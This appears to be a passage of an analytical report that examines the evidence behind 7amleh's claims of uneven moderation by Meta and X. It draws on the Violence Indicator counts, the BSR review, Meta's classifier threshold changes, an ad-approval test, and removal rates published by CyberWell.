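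It is unclear whether the study used the Violence Indicator, because the announcement mentions only "an AI-powered language model". A model that wrongly flagged 16% of harmless posts could not produce a figure as low as 6.7% on its own. So either the election study's model raises far fewer false alarms, or 7amleh removed many of them afterwards, through human review or by discarding posts about other targets.

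## How 7amleh uses the counts to press platforms

7amleh accuses Meta and X of enforcing their rules unequally. It argues that they leave large numbers of hateful Hebrew posts online while removing or hiding Palestinian posts that break no rules, and that the hatred left online feeds attacks on Palestinians offline. The Violence Indicator provides figures only for the hateful Hebrew posts that stay online. For the removed or hidden Palestinian posts, 7amleh relies mostly on submitted cases.

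### From the first briefing to the report on Meta

In its briefing of early November 2023, 7amleh used the Indicator mainly to criticize X. The tool had flagged more than half a million posts, and 7amleh thought X probably had so much harmful content because the company had no Hebrew classifier. That may be right, but a surge in angry users would also raise the count.

The briefing's criticism of Meta relied on submitted cases and paired examples. Meta blocked the Arabic hashtag for "Al-Aqsa Flood", Hamas's name for its attack, but not the Hebrew one for "Swords of Iron", Israel's name for its military operation. The two are not quite equivalent under Meta's rules, which designate Hamas a terrorist organisation. A better example is the Hebrew hashtag for "Erase Gaza", which 7amleh found still active on Instagram.

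A year later, 7amleh was also using the Indicator's overall total against Meta. According to Dawn's *Meta 'silencing Palestinian content and suppressing the Palestinian narrative'*, a 7amleh report on Meta cited more than 15 million inciting Hebrew posts since October 2023. Most of the posts the Indicator flagged were on X, so most of the 15 million are not evidence about Meta.

*Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content During Genocide in Gaza* (Abukhater, 2025) instead uses a Facebook figure of over 2.5 million flagged posts in 2024. These included more than 208,000 instances of hate speech, over 410,000 smears against individuals and 17,403 cases of incitement. The three categories make up about a quarter of the total, and incitement alone makes up 0.7%. Abukhater acknowledges that the figures cover more than incitement.

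The phrase "Erase Gaza" also appears more than 18,000 times in the Indicator's database, in Hebrew Facebook comments from 2024. 7amleh calls the phrase obvious incitement, yet the whole incitement category contains fewer comments than that. The model probably put many of these comments in other categories or did not flag them.

### The demands

In November 2023, 7amleh addressed one list of demands to all platforms, including X. It asked them to:

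- answer every report from civil society groups promptly and with reasons;
- hire moderators who know the region's languages and politics;
- meet Palestinian organisations regularly, not only during fighting;
- carry out regular human rights reviews and follow the recommendations;
- disclose government removal requests, how well their automated moderation works, and the keywords they use in Arabic and Hebrew.

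7amleh has not published the Indicator's own keyword list. It criticised X for showing little interest in working with civil society and for leaving dangerous posts online with notes and warning labels.

Abukhater makes more specific demands of Meta, including a better Hebrew classifier, trained Hebrew moderators and the same accuracy checks it runs for Arabic. Abukhater also wants Meta to find incitement without waiting for outside groups to report it, to assess its risk of contributing to genocide, and to commit publicly not to be complicit in atrocity crimes.

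### What a flagged post does not show

A post can meet the Indicator's broad definitions without breaking a platform's rules. Some of Abukhater's examples, which researchers picked by hand, are doubtful violations. In one, the Israeli group Im Tirtzu calls for an end to humanitarian aid to Gaza. In another, Israel's UN ambassador, Danny Danon, uses the phrase "vile human animals" in a post about the kidnapping of soldiers, which a moderator could take to mean the kidnappers rather than Palestinians in general. By contrast, Avigdor Liberman's "There are no innocents in Gaza" plainly covers the whole population.

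Meta has sometimes disagreed with 7amleh outright. In April 2025, a group that Abukhater describes as associated with the Israeli army posted "Nakba 1948 - 2025", with a line suggesting that a second mass displacement was achievable. 7amleh escalated the post to Meta, which found no violation.

The counts also don't show how many flagged posts anyone reported or how many the platforms later removed, and 7amleh does not publish those figures. A company that deleted every flagged post the next day could have the same total as one that deleted none.

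To show uneven enforcement, 7amleh would also need to know how platforms treat comparable posts in Arabic. The Arabic Indicator does not provide this information, because it tracks hostility among Palestinians.

### The review that Meta commissioned

Better evidence comes from a review by BSR, a business network and consultancy that Meta hired in September 2021. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) announced the results on 22 September 2022 in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*. The review covers only the fighting of May 2021, so it is not evidence of how Meta behaved in the Gaza war.

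BSR examined internal data and individual cases, and interviewed Meta's staff and outside groups. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also detected potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones. Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay online, largely because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks.

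These findings support the first three steps of 7amleh's argument, with some qualifications. BSR had no figures for how much content in each language broke the rules, so some of the difference in enforcement could reflect a difference in violations. Meta also wrongly removed Israeli posts and left up some incitement against Israelis.

BSR found no intentional bias, but it found several cases of unintentional bias, in which neutral-looking policies affected Palestinians more. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but called Meta's censorship "constant and deliberate", although BSR's evidence does not support the claim that it was deliberate.

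7amleh and Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University have since analysed 3,520 user-submitted cases of restrictions on Palestinians on Facebook and Instagram between 2021 and 2025. Kishtwari (2026) wrote in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* that the research had "confirmed" systematic removal. The cases document many restrictions, but because people chose to submit them, they cannot show how often Meta restricts Palestinians or whether it treats Israelis better.

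Government requests may explain some removals. Qadi cites a Drop Site News report, based on leaked data, that Meta complied with 94% of Israel's takedown requests after 7 October 2023 and removed over 90,000 posts.

### Meta's Hebrew classifier and its lower threshold

In response to BSR, Meta (2022) said that since May 2021 it had launched a Hebrew classifier for "hostile speech". It announced an update in September 2023, according to APC. In October 2023, Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because Meta had too little data for it to work properly. The Wall Street Journal revealed this, as quoted in The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023).

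The Journal also reported that Meta had made its filters stricter for Palestinians. These filters estimate how likely a comment is to break the rules and suppress it if that likelihood is above a threshold. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta lowered the threshold from 80% to 40% after the Hamas attack, when violent content surged. Violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold there to 25%. Newley (2023), in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, quotes an employee who objected that the company's words and actions "seem completely opposed".

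A Meta spokesperson said that more Palestinian comments broke the rules and that the company wanted to match the results in other regions. That makes sense if the aim is to leave a similar amount of abuse visible everywhere, but it also hides harmless Palestinian comments. If the estimates are accurate, three out of four comments that score exactly 25% break no rule. The estimates may well be inaccurate, since BSR had warned that Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect.

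Meta intended the change to be temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December 2023, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, available on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. The board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the company's removal of an Instagram video about a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza.

Later evidence suggests that Hebrew moderation remained weak. Abukhater cites a 2024 Guardian investigation that found Meta systematically scored the accuracy of its moderation decisions in Arabic but not in Hebrew. In August 2024, Instagram users shared templates reading "I also say: Erase Gaza" tens of thousands of times. Still, Abukhater acknowledges that some of the worst Hebrew terms have become harder to find. Nashif similarly told Columbia Journalism Review, "They're doing something. But it's not very effective."

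7amleh also tested Meta directly. In May 2025 it submitted 40 Hebrew advertisements containing incitement or calls to erase Gaza or the Palestinians, including one about burning Gaza "with all its inhabitants". Meta approved all 40, and 7amleh never ran them. This is much more direct evidence than the Indicator's count because 7amleh knew what each advertisement said and what Meta decided, but advertisements may go through different checks from ordinary posts. In a similar test in 2023, Meta approved Arabic advertisements as well as Hebrew ones.

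### Meta's changes in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on severe violations. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta would act on milder violations only if users reported them, and would require much higher confidence before its systems removed a post. The change could help Palestinians whose posts Meta would otherwise have removed by mistake. It also means that milder Hebrew abuse stays online unless somebody reports it, which makes groups such as 7amleh more important to enforcement.

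In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) said it had fully implemented 16 of the 21. Those 16 include at least one that Meta had agreed to implement only in part. One real improvement was a system, launched in November 2024, that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect.

Meta cited limited resources when it took no further action on a proposal to track how much hate speech is aimed at particular groups, such as Arabs or Jews. Those figures would have been a useful check on the Indicator, since Meta can see far more of its own platforms than 7amleh can.

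### What happens to the posts 7amleh reports

Submitted cases are better evidence of enforcement than flagged posts, because 7amleh records how the platforms respond to them. Between October 2023 and May 2025, 7amleh escalated 2,265 cases of harmful content on Meta's platforms. Meta removed most of it, according to Abukhater. When it removed a post, Meta presumably agreed that the post broke its rules and that its own systems had missed it.

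The results for 2025, which cover all platforms, look weaker. Of the 2,910 violent-content cases, 7amleh escalated 1,271, and Qadi does not explain why staff held back the other 1,639. Qadi classifies the responses as removed, negative, in process or other. The largest group contains 797 cases, so platforms removed the post in at most 63% of escalated cases, or 27% of all 2,910.

The true share is probably well below that. For the first half of the year, 7amleh (2025) reported 1,174 violent-content cases but only 205 successes, which include restored accounts and pages. More cases were pending.

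CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism in English and Arabic, publishes removal rates for the posts it finds. In CyberWell's *The State of Online Antisemitism 2025*, the average rate is 52.4%. CyberWell gives a separate rate for the posts it escalated as violations of a platform's own rules.

| Platform | Removal rate, all antisemitic posts | Removal rate, escalated posts that broke platform rules |
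|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 88.8% | 92.6% |
| Meta | 57.3% | 76.6% |
| YouTube | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| X | 29.5% | 32.5% |

For Meta, the two rates differ by 19 points. Citing only the lower rate would make Meta look much worse at enforcing its rules than it is. The Indicator's totals have the same problem because they do not separate hateful posts from rule-breaking ones.

CyberWell's method has weaknesses too. CyberWell campaigns on the problem it measures, and it decides for itself which posts break the rules. YouTube's removal rate nearly doubled in 2025, which CyberWell attributes largely to its new status as a priority flagger, so the rates partly reflect how seriously a platform takes whoever reports the post. The rates also cover no Hebrew posts, so they can't be used to tell whether Meta protects Jews better than Palestinians. Even so, 7amleh could publish similar removal rates for the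 cases it submits.

### X's Hebrew moderation

X's transparency report listed 12 moderators who spoke Arabic and two who spoke Hebrew, according to Daily Dot. Arabic has far more speakers, so these numbers do not show that X neglects Hebrew in particular. But two people could not keep up by hand with the posts the Indicator flagged on X in 2024, which averaged about 27,000 a day.

Much therefore depends on automation. In its *DSA Transparency Report* (2024), published under the EU's Digital Services Act, X says it tests each algorithm before launch by having people review a statistically significant sample. This general description does not establish whether X has an effective Hebrew classifier. According to INACH's *Overview of the Latest DSA Transparency Reports from VLOPs*, X's April 2025 report did not meaningfully link the number of hate-speech complaints to the number of removals.

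The charge of uneven enforcement fits X less well than Meta. 7amleh itself said in 2023 that censorship of Palestinians was less common on X. In 7amleh's *Quarterly Report* (2026), all 261 cases about X from the first three months of the year concern violent content. X also removed less than a third of the antisemitic posts that CyberWell found. It seems to leave up a lot of hate of all kinds, which is a serious failing but different from favouring Israelis.

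### How the companies have responded

Meta has publicly pledged to apply its rules equally. After users complained that Instagram was hiding Palestinian flag emojis, spokesperson Andy Stone told The Intercept that Meta had no separate standards for the flag and hid it only in contexts that broke the rules. But The Intercept found hidden comments that contained only emojis. Meta did not respond to Middle East Eye about Nashif's more recent accusation that it had ignored "many alerts and warnings" about Hebrew incitement.

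X gave a more general reply. In October 2023, Linda Yaccarino, then its chief executive, said the company had moved resources and refocused teams to deal with the crisis.

Neither company appears to have publicly disputed the Indicator's method, and no platform is known to have acted on its data. The removals that 7amleh reports come from submitted cases. Abukhater suggests that Meta may use 7amleh's escalated posts to train its models, but offers no evidence.

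BSR found Arabic incitement against Israelis that Meta missed and Israeli posts that Meta wrongly removed, neither of which 7amleh's Hebrew counts cover. An organisation for Palestinian rights has good reason to concentrate on Palestinians, but its data provides only half of what is needed to compare the two sides.

### From posts to violence

The last step of 7amleh's argument, that online hate feeds violence, has support from other conflicts. Abukhater cites Rwanda, where a radio station revealed where Tutsi families were during the 1994 genocide, and Myanmar, where Facebook admitted failing to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Meta used to state in its rules that hate speech may sometimes promote offline violence. Fortune (2025) reported that the company deleted that sentence in January 2025.

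The evidence for the West Bank is more mixed. Abukhater writes that finance minister Bezalel Smotrich's March 2023 call to "wipe out Huwara" preceded the settlers' attack on the village, but the attack took place in late February. FakeReporter, an Israeli group, offers a stronger example. It found settlers planning attacks in WhatsApp groups, though the Indicator does not monitor private groups there.

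In November 2026, 7amleh's *Harvest of Incitement* analysed a much smaller set of 52 public Hebrew Facebook posts about Palestinian olive harvesters and the activists who accompany them, most from the first half of October. One post called for live ammunition to be used against harvesters. Another 32 called for activists to be deported, arrested or restricted, and 34 described them as foreign "anarchists". Many of these posts are political demands that Meta might reasonably allow, but 52 posts are few enough to check individually.

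The posts named five Palestinian villages, and 7amleh found reports of settler attacks or disruption to the harvest in four of them. In Duma, harvesters were attacked three days after an incident that one of the posts described. This does not show that the posts caused the violence, because settler attacks were rising during the harvest anyway. To test for an effect, 7amleh would need to compare the named villages with similar ones that nobody had posted about.

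7amleh asked Meta to remove the incitement, hold the accounts responsible and treat the harvest as a period of heightened risk. In the study, three accounts received 78% of all interactions with the posts, which gives Meta an easier place to start than a total in the millions.
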